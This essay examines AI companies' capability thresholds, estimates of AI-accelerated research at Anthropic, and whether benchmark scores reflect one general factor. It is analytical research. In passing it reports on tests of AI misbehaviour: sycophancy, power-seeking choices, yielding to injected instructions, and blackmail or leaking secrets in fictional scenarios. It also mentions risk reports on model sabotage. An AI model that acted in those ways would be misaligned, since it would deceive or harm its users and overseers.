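An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model with its ordinary protections, called ASL-2, only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed stronger protections, called ASL-3. If tests could not show that a model was far enough away, it did not qualify for ASL-2, even if nobody had shown that it was dangerous.

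Anthropic has since activated ASL-3, and version 3.4 commits it to keeping protections at least as strong as ASL-3's for models past the threshold for known weapons. These protections include classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also pays people to find ways around the safeguards, monitors attempts at misuse and guards its models against theft. It plans to extend protections at least this strong to more kinds of use as models approach the threshold for novel weapons.

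For Anthropic's strongest models, a further rise in a biology score changes little at the lower threshold, because the protections are already on. This precaution hinders legitimate researchers, whose questions can look like an attacker's, so Anthropic exempts some trusted users from the classifiers. The policy does not settle when a model has crossed into the tier for novel weapons. That depends on whether the model can replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, which no quick test comes close to measuring.

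### AI research: judgement after the tests ran out

In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below one of its AI research thresholds, then called AI R&D-4. Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. The higher tier required a similar case about misalignment, so Opus 4.6 received one of that tier's main safeguards while staying in the lower tier.

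A forum thread started by wunan describes one of the system cards that Anthropic releases with its models. The card reported that all the tests of AI research skill were close to saturation. Anthropic also asked its staff how much the models helped them. Among heavy users, the median estimate was a twofold speed-up, and the mean was more than threefold.

A later survey put the productivity gain from Claude Mythos at fourfold. Redwood Research's blog post *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a gain of that size as very unlikely, at least if it means that the help is worth as much as having every employee do four hours of work in each hour.

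Anthropic used this kind of evidence in its February 2026 Risk Report, which relied on internal tests of research skill, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) judged that the Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. It found that the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample and the coarseness and framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

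METR was criticizing the argument, and could do so without believing that the model was dangerous. If the tests are saturated and the survey is weak, the remaining support for the lower tier is the judgement of the company's own experts. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed steadier measures, including how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute.

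### What it means to double the rate of progress

Even a reliable survey would not show whether Anthropic's threshold had been met, because the threshold concerns the pace of AI progress, which depends on much more than how fast researchers work. The company considers the threshold met if it observes or expects general capability to progress at double the earlier rate, and if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of that doubling. The earlier rate is the fastest the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

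Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, compute triples and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, which together multiply effective compute by 9. At double the rate, effective compute grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

If compute still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold to reach 81. That is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas, so working faster doesn't speed up discovery by the same amount. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and experiments matter equally. In that model, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in the pace of algorithmic progress:

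labour speed-up = (algorithmic speed-up)²

Tripling the pace of algorithmic progress would therefore require researchers to work nine times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is four to nine times, or perhaps ten after allowing for the easiest discoveries being gone.

The fourfold productivity gain from Mythos, if it were real, would only double the pace of algorithmic progress in this model. Effective compute would grow 27-fold (3 × 9) in a year, which is one and a half times the normal pace. Staff could therefore report a huge productivity gain while the company remained well below its threshold. Cotra also cites informal reports from Anthropic employees of a roughly twelvefold gain from newer internal models. That would be enough to reach the threshold, but these reports have the same weaknesses as the earlier surveys.

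### The August report

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet doubled the speed of the company's research, although Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into its products. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this conclusion and that its most concrete tests of AI research skill had begun to saturate.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

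The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate, yet the public wording put the company clearly on one side of the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because METR described the threshold as an early warning, which should come before the danger does.

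### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published a broader study on the same day, 5 November. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining training compute, staffing data, staff surveys and test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace.

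METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. For example, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase.

The estimates vary with the choice of models and method. The table adds figures from Anthropic's system cards and METR's analysis, as described in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

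| Source of the estimate | Pace compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku system card | about 1.7 times |
| Capability index with newer internal models added | about 1.9 times |
| Leading indicator from the private August report | 1.97 times |
| METR's analysis with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| Range across METR's ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

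The capability index, which Kaplan used in his reply to Pachocki, is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump when Mythos appeared. The case for a lasting acceleration depends on unreleased models, whose results outsiders can't reproduce.

METR reached its conclusion by judgment, not by applying a formula to these figures. Brinsa reports that, after considering all the evidence, most of the staff who worked on the study judged a doubling likely. Much of that evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, so the pace may differ for work that is harder to score.

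The public can check little of this process. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed which important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

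Mowshowitz infers from the redactions that the hidden case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. That may be right, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The judgement rests on varied evidence, but the public part is largely one proxy, a capability index, and outside readers have to trust METR about the rest.

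Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material, concluded from the published version that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. The policy's wording supports that reading, since it requires only that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling and that the link to automation be plausible.

### The threshold Anthropic crossed without a model

Anthropic reached the same conclusion a few days later. In early November, it had told investors in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that an amendment of 10 November declared the threshold met, based on the company's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, but called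 this assessment uncertain.

A forecast therefore determined the outcome. The measured figures had hardly changed. The company's answer was "not yet" in August, when an indicator stood at 1.97, and "yes" in November, when an index showed about 1.9. Nobody could have predicted both decisions from the estimated acceleration alone. But the estimate was so close to the threshold that the company's view of the next few months could decide the tier.

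The decision also fits awkwardly with the rest of the policy, which requires outside review of heavily redacted reports covering models past this threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold as a company but none of its current models has, the wording could be read to mean that the review requirement does not yet apply. METR's reviews make this question less pressing for now, but they depend partly on Anthropic's willingness to continue them.

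On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Version 3.4 doesn't make such a pause automatic at any of its thresholds, but it lets the company pause whenever it thinks it should. A pause on general release keeps new models away from most outside users, but it doesn't by itself stop Anthropic from using them in its own research, where the risk behind the automated research threshold arises.

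## Whether many benchmarks measure one thing

The benchmark scores of AI models largely rise and fall together, so tiers based on many tests can still in effect depend on one number.

Epoch AI compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order. Suppose a company runs ten tests that all correlate with one another at 0.73, and each score is the sum of a shared ability and something specific to the test. The shared ability then accounts for 73% of the variation in any one score. When the company averages the ten scores, the specific parts largely cancel out, and the shared ability accounts for 96% of the variation. The average therefore measures almost nothing but general capability, even if the tests were chosen to examine ten different skills.

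### Four models and three tests

Researchers use principal component analysis to measure how much a set of tests has in common. The method finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most from model to model, and this combination is called the first principal component. The models and test scores below are invented.

| Model | Mathematics | Hacking | Biology | First component | Second component |
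|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 10 | 10 | −2.2 | 0 |
| Q | 30 | 30 | 30 | −1.0 | 0 |
| R | 75 | 90 | 60 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| S | 75 | 60 | 90 | 1.6 | −0.7 |

We first put the tests on the same scale so that a test with widely spread scores doesn't dominate. For each test, we subtract the average from each score and divide by the standard deviation. The average hacking score is 47.5 and the standard deviation is 30.3, so R's score of 90 becomes 1.40. Each test now has a variance of 1, so the three have a total variance of 3.

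We then choose three weights, whose squares must add up to 1, to give the combination with the largest variance. The weights are about 0.60 for mathematics and 0.56 each for hacking and biology, so this combination, called the first component, is close to a plain average. Its variance is 2.76, or 92% of the total.

The second component is the combination of scores that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first. Here it is the difference between the hacking and biology scores, and it accounts for the remaining 8% of the variation. A third component would account for none, because each model's mathematics score is exactly halfway between its other two scores.

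### How a capability index is built

Principal component analysis needs a score for every model on every test, or a guess at each missing one. Models released years apart have often taken different tests, since developers stop using a test once it becomes too easy. Ho and colleagues dealt with this by giving every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

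A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The number a sets how quickly scores rise with capability. If a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model one unit below it scores 27%.

Models that have taken both an old test and a new one link the two. Suppose the slope a is 1 for both tests and the old test has a difficulty of 0. An old model scores 73% on it, so the model's capability is 1. The same model scores 27% on the newer test, so that test's difficulty is 2. A new model that scores 73% on the newer test has a capability of 3, even though it never took the old one. Ho and colleagues fitted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best reproduced 1,324 real scores.

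Epoch AI's public index, which combines 41 benchmarks, uses this method. Epoch AI chose the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Kaplan used Anthropic's version when he argued against relying on pretraining loss.

The formula assumes from the start that one number describes each model. It would produce an index even if the benchmarks had nothing in common, so the existence of an index is no evidence for a general ability. Better evidence is that the formula reproduces individual scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81% of the variation on average. The index also predicted how long a task a model could complete, measured by the time the task takes a person, with an R² of 0.85. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. (R² is the share of variation that a prediction accounts for.)

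The choice of benchmarks still affects the result. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on the index despite being very capable in its own field. If a regulator based its tiers on the index, a model that was excellent at biology and poor at everything else could end up in the low tier.

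### How much one component explains

In an early large study, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 models from 21 families. The models had been pretrained but not trained further as assistants, and the benchmarks included tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. The researchers interpreted the first as general capability, the second as reasoning and the third as programming.

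Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9). So for models from one family, a tier based on these eight tests would differ little from a tier based on compute.

The pattern also appears in much newer models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks, using results taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. (The same model with two reasoning settings counts as two configurations.) Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or multi-step tasks with software tools. The first component explained 79.4% of the variance.

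Even random scores have a first component, so Zhu used Horn's parallel analysis to compare the result with random data of the same size. The first component accounted for as much variance as 9.5 of the 12 benchmarks, while the first component of random data rarely accounts for more than 1.8 benchmarks' worth. The second component accounted for only 0.9 benchmarks' worth, less than random data can produce. By this standard, the 12 benchmarks have one common factor, and the four economic benchmarks do not form a separate one.

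Zhu then hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but larger than chance would explain, and it extended to most of the other benchmarks. However, it reversed with methods based on decision trees, which made worse predictions overall. One number captures most of what these tests measure, but it probably leaves out something useful.

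Release date alone explained about half of the variation in the common factor. When Zhu removed the trend over time, the factor's share of the variance that the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the uncertainty range for that drop includes zero.

The number of components researchers find also depends on their counting rules. Zhu notes that Burnell and colleagues found three factors in 29 models, while Maimon and colleagues found eight in 60 models, using a different rule and a larger set of tests.

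### Signs of a second dimension

A model can do better than its general score predicts on one kind of task and worse on another. Ho and colleagues found that their formula underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a programming benchmark and overestimated several Claude models on a benchmark that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

They also point to a principal component analysis of nearly the same data, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. The analysis used only benchmarks created since 2023, and its first component explained about half of the variance, much less than in Ruan's or Zhu's data. The second component was of borderline statistical significance. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored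 highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

General capability may also explain less of the variation in scores among newer models. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, grouped models by period and analysed the same four benchmarks in each. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers began to release reasoning models. In studies of human intelligence, the usual figure is 40% to 60%.

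Four models are far too few to establish a decline. With four, the first component explains at least a third of the variance even if the scores are unrelated, and usually much more. Krakauer treats the finding as provisional. Zhu's 79.4%, from a much larger and later sample, is strong evidence that general capability still accounts for most of the variation in scores when the sample includes weaker models as well as the best ones.

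### Do safety tests measure something else?

A company might try to escape this problem by adding safety benchmarks. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, devised a way to check whether such benchmarks add new information. They collected 26 chat models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component of those scores, which explained about 71% of the variance, as each model's capability score. They then calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. They repeated the comparison with training compute in place of capability for the 21 models whose compute was known or estimated.

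The table shows some of their results. A higher score on each benchmark means safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score requires | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
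| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied largely measured general capability and compute. Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 in their data, and the ETHICS benchmark correlated with general capability at least that strongly. They worried that a developer could train a bigger model and present its higher score as progress on safety.

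A strong negative correlation with capability also makes a test redundant for setting tiers. If sycophancy reliably gets worse as models become more capable, an assessor can guess the sycophancy score from the capability score. Tests of weapons knowledge correlated with capability even more strongly. Benchmarks with correlations near zero, such as the tests of bias and resistance to jailbreaks, could add the most information to a capability score, although a weak correlation doesn't prove that a test measures anything useful.

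The scoring rule can matter as much as the subject of the test. Ren and colleagues used the same questions to score models in two ways on calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also rewards correct answers. A measure that isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.20.

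### When safety tests disagree

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares three safety benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The researchers ran all three on the same 18 models from 2024 and 2025. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if records of an agent's actions are unsafe. InjecAgent tests whether a model resists instructions an attacker has hidden in material it reads. AgentHarm tests whether a model carries out harmful tasks. The table gives the scores of four of the models, from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The R-Judge figure is the share of harmless records that the model correctly judged harmless.

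| Model | R-Judge | InjecAgent | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of all 18 models and the worst R-Judge score. This may be partly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can score well because it is incompetent.

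Wang and colleagues also gave the models two knowledge tests and analysed all five sets of scores together. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. When they used the models' ranks, the first component explained 41% of the variance, compared with typically 34% for shuffled scores. A component needed about 44% to pass Horn's parallel analysis, so no common factor passed.

With only 18 models, the analysis could have missed a weak common factor. Small samples can be misleading. In Wang and colleagues' first seven models, R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64, which suggested a trade-off between the two kinds of safety, but the correlation across all 18 was 0.02.

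These results are compatible with Zhu's because Zhu's benchmarks measure how well models can perform tasks, while most of Wang's safety tests measure what models do when someone tempts or tricks them. Developers can change this behaviour through safety training without changing a model's capabilities much. Wang and colleagues also used fictional scenarios to score how reliably models avoided blackmail and leaking secrets. Among models with high knowledge scores, these reliability scores ranged from 0.01 to 1.00.

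A tier based on behaviour is therefore harder to reduce to general capability than one based on ability. Anthropic's thresholds for weapons and automated research describe abilities, so the evidence for a dominant component applies most directly to them. Its threshold for misaligned AI also depends on the model's behaviour.

### Why capability scores rise together

A dominant first component shows that scores move together, but not why they do. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on very different tasks, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, each skill needs separate work, and scores rise together because customers want models with many skills and developers pay for all of them.

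Benchmark scores would look much the same whether one general ability caused them or they were correlated for other reasons. Krakauer draws a similar distinction from psychology, where a general factor can summarise test results without being a real mental ability that causes them. Krakauer adds that developers train on overlapping internet data and try to do well on known benchmarks. Later models also tend to beat earlier ones at everything, which produces correlations whatever the cause.

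The difference matters when a company uses general capability to judge a skill it has not tested. In the deep world, a high general score is good evidence that the model also has the untested skill, but in the contingent world this is true only if the developer worked on that skill or something close to it. Epoch AI sees Claude's unusual profile as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models did not become equally good at advanced mathematics.

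### The narrow range at the frontier

Most studies of benchmarks mix weak models with strong ones, which raises the correlations between scores. Tier decisions usually concern a few new models of similar general ability. Epoch AI notes that benchmarks may rank models differently when the models all come from a short period.

A simple formula shows how large this effect can be. If two test scores each consist of a shared ability plus an independent part of equal variance, then:

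correlation = shared variance ÷ (shared variance + specific variance)

If the specific variance is 1, a correlation of 0.73 implies a shared variance of 2.7. Among models whose general ability is half as spread out, the shared variance falls to a quarter of that, about 0.68, and the correlation falls to 0.40. If the spread is a sixth of the original, the correlation is only 0.07.

A sixth is realistic. The well-known models that Ho and colleagues list range from 1.40 for Claude 2.0 to 2.65 for GPT-5, but their ten most capable models were within about 0.2 of one another. The calculation assumes that specific strengths vary as much among the best models as among the rest, which nobody has established. If leading developers all work on the same skills, specific strengths will vary less among the best models, and the correlation will fall less than calculated.

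Suppose a company's high tier includes every model that scores at least 80 in biology. Of the four invented models, only S qualifies, but R has the same first-component score. Someone who always guessed "low" would be right about three of the four, and knowing the first component would not help them do better. Goodman and Kruskal's lambda, the share of errors that a proxy removes, is therefore 0, although the component explains 92% of the variance.

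Adding weak models to the sample increases the share of variance that the first component explains, but it doesn't help the company. If the sample had four more models, two with P's scores and two with Q's, the first component would explain 95% of the variance, but R and S would still be tied.

Small differences at the frontier may also be noise. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and reports that total scores contain substantial measurement error, which makes it unclear when a higher rank reflects greater ability. Averaging many tests reduces this error, but it also hides the specific strengths that separate R from S, who both average 75. A company that wants to measure a model's ability in biology can avoid this problem by averaging several biology tests separately from hacking and mathematics tests.

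## How well general measures track dangerous capabilities

A general score can mislead a regulator in two ways. A model may do better or worse on tests of a dangerous skill than its general score predicts, and people who use the model may achieve more or less than those tests predict. The size of each error differs between biology, cyberattacks and AI research.

### Biology on screen and in the laboratory

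Ren and colleagues found that, across models of very different strength, general capability is a good predictor of scores on written tests of weapons knowledge.

General measures become a worse guide to dangerous capabilities as the questions get closer to misuse. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing models on chemical and biological hazards, has more than 3,000 questions on the underlying science and smaller sets on narrower subjects. Some models scored much lower on a set of 138 questions about enabling knowledge than on the full question bank. The drop was 16.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and 14.8 for the much newer Kimi K3. The researchers conclude that general scientific skill overstates what a model knows about hazards in practice.

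For assigning tiers, the size of the drop matters less than whether it differs between models. If every model lost 15 points, the smaller set would just be harder, and a regulator could still rank models by their general scores. Claude 3 Haiku and Kimi K3 lost similar amounts, so their general scores probably rank them correctly even though they overstate their knowledge. General scores are more likely to misrank either model against one that lost little.

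Two trials published in February 2026, one on computers and one in a laboratory, examined how much models from about mid-2025 helped people do the work.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked on eight sets of computer-based tasks, using either the internet alone or the internet and several AI models. Ten participants without a scientific background alternated between the two conditions, while the other 47, who had scientific and programming experience, stayed in one. The novices were about four times as accurate with AI as without it.

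Zhang and colleagues had expert results for four tests, and on three of them novices with AI also beat experts without it. The comparison favours the novices because they had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so a model's own score overstated how well these users performed with it.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work with or without AI in a real laboratory. The five tasks together resembled the work of producing a virus. Participants received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose their own materials. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

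| | Computer-based trial (Zhang and colleagues) | Laboratory trial (Hong and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Time available | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Estimated effect of AI, with uncertainty range | 4.16 times (2.63 to 6.87) | 1.42 times on a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

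Only four people with AI and five without completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial. With so few successes, the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it more than two and a half times. Hong and colleagues got the estimate of 1.42 from an analysis they added afterwards, which combined all five tasks.

The AI group did get further. A larger share of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers monitored, and those who grew cells successfully did so about six days earlier. But the models often made mistakes on a task that required precise design, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Laboratory work also takes manual skill, which written tests don't measure.

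The choice between these trials would have a large effect on a risk estimate. If attackers succeeded in 20 of 1,000 attempts without AI, multiplying their chance of success by 4.16 would add about 63 successes, while multiplying it by 1.42 would add about 8. An assessor who used the computer-based result would therefore predict more than seven times as much added harm. Both multipliers are only illustrations, because neither trial measured real attacks.

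Newer models may no longer make the design mistakes that held participants back. If so, their practical help could rise sharply while their written test scores, already close to the maximum, hardly move. A company that relied on the written tests wouldn't notice the change.

### Specialised biological models

ESM3 is an extreme example of a specialised model that a general index underrates. The ESM3 family of models can predict and design proteins from partial information about their sequence, structure and function, but it can't answer questions in English or write computer programs.

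*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that ESM3's developers should have to assess and reduce its risks under the EU's stricter rules. The paper divides a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judges that ESM3 could make four of them easier. These judgements are subjective and based on the model's documentation rather than experiments. The paper also cites researchers who think today's biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real risk.

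ESM3's training compute, 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP, is about a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk models. The paper attributes this figure to the smallest ESM3 model, which has 1.4 billion parameters, but it seems to belong to the largest, which has 98 billion. By the standard formula, one pass through the 771 billion training tokens takes the small model about 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so it would have needed about 165 passes to reach the reported total. The large model would have needed only two or three.

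If the small model also made two or three passes over its training data, its training took less than 2 × 10^22 FLOP. It is the only one of the three ESM3 models that anyone can download, since the developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the larger two through an online service with safety filters. A separate threshold of 10^23 FLOP for biological models, like the one in the rescinded US order, would cover the largest ESM3 model but probably miss the downloadable one.

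In the EU, a lower threshold wouldn't be enough to cover even the largest ESM3 model. The higher tier is only for general-purpose models, which the Commission normally expects to generate language, images or video, and ESM3 generates none of these. *The Case for ESM3* proposes that the Commission read "general-purpose" more broadly, so that a wide range of tasks within biology would count. It also suggests amending the Act to allow designation of dangerous models that are not general-purpose.

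*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns that a biological model can solve some tests on genetic sequences using simple features such as sequence length. A high score may therefore reflect biological ability in one model and a statistical shortcut in another. To tell which, an assessor would have to change the test so that the shortcut no longer worked.

### Removing a dangerous skill

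Hacking takes place on a computer, so a hacking test can be much more realistic than a written biology test. Hacking also draws on programming skill, which developers improve for commercial reasons, so it is hard to build a strong programming model that is bad at hacking.

The Chinese developer Moonshot tried to weaken the link between general capability and hacking skill in Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data to limit misuse. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

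The model would have gained 57.5 points over its predecessor if Moonshot had left the cyberattack material in. Removing it reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or 17%. That share probably understates the effect, because differences shrink near the top of a test, where few unsolved tasks remain. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used for their capability index, the removal reduced the gain by about 27%. Most of the new hacking skill must have come from general improvement or from material that Moonshot left in.

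A general index would have correctly predicted that K3.1 Pro was much better at hacking than its predecessor. But it might not have distinguished the released model from a version trained with the cyberattack material, if the two were equally good at everything else. The released model failed 19% of the test, twice as much as the 9.5% the other version would have failed.

Knowledge of biological hazards may be easier to separate from general ability. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a method that removes such knowledge from a trained model. The method lowered scores on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, while largely preserving general capability. A tier based on a general index would overstate the danger of a model treated this way.

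Removal is less reliable for open-weight models, because people who download them can try to train the missing material back in. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro's weights public on 4 November. A test of the released version may therefore understate what a determined attacker could get the model to do.

### How far open models lag in hacking

Two estimates suggest that open-weight models lag further behind in cybersecurity than in general capability. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) estimated the cybersecurity gap at six to seven months. In December, Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) estimated the general gap at about three months, using scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

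The difference matters to defenders, who want to know how long they have before a closed model's hacking skills appear in a model that anyone can download. If they relied on the general index, they might expect those skills three or four months too early. That error would be safe, but a general index could just as easily lead them to expect the skills too late if an open developer concentrated on hacking.

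The two figures don't prove a difference, though. Epoch AI published its estimate on 16 October, a week before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, while Raschka's figure is for that model. So the gap in hacking may also have narrowed by December. On the other hand, K3.1 Pro is weaker at hacking than it would have been with the cyberattack material, which may have kept the gap in hacking wider than the general one. The methods also differ, so measuring both gaps for the same models on the same date would make the comparison much stronger.

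### Hacking tests and real attacks

Companies usually define their cyber thresholds by what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI's "High" level, for example, covers a model that can automate complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Meta starts from an outcome, such as breaking into a fully updated corporate network, and lists the abilities a model would need.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) compared these definitions in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* and found that many rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow attack scenarios. They judged the thresholds to be weakly connected to evidence of real harm. Even if a model solved every exercise in a hacking test, for instance, nobody would know how much that reduced the cost of a successful attack.

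Reports of real attacks fill part of this gap. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month in early 2025. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

Unlike a trial, these cases have no comparison group. Nobody knows how many organisations the criminal would have broken into without AI, or how many other people tried and failed. But the cases show that models from 2025, though much weaker than those of late 2026, could already help with serious attacks. A modest score on a difficult hacking test therefore didn't prove that a model was harmless.

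### The same model under different test conditions

A test score also depends on how much computation the testers let a model use. Testers usually set a token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write during a task. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute tested leading models with budgets from small to very large. It found that in hacking and software engineering, models need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled person longer. They need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week-long task.

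A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for judging danger. One of AISI's simulated networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI summarises a model's hacking ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with an 80% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human.

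| Test | Change in token budget | Effect on the best or tested models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tasks | 2.5 million to 50 million | Time horizon rises from about 2 hours to 14 |
| Two software engineering benchmarks | 1 million to 10 million | Performance rises by about 25% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test | 1 million to 5 million | Performance rises by about 22% |
| HealthBench, a test of medical answers | Beyond the usual budget | No further gain |

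If a company's high tier covered models with a time horizon in hacking above eight hours, the best models would be in the low tier with the smaller budget and in the high tier with the larger one. Their training compute, parameters and pretraining loss would be the same in both cases.

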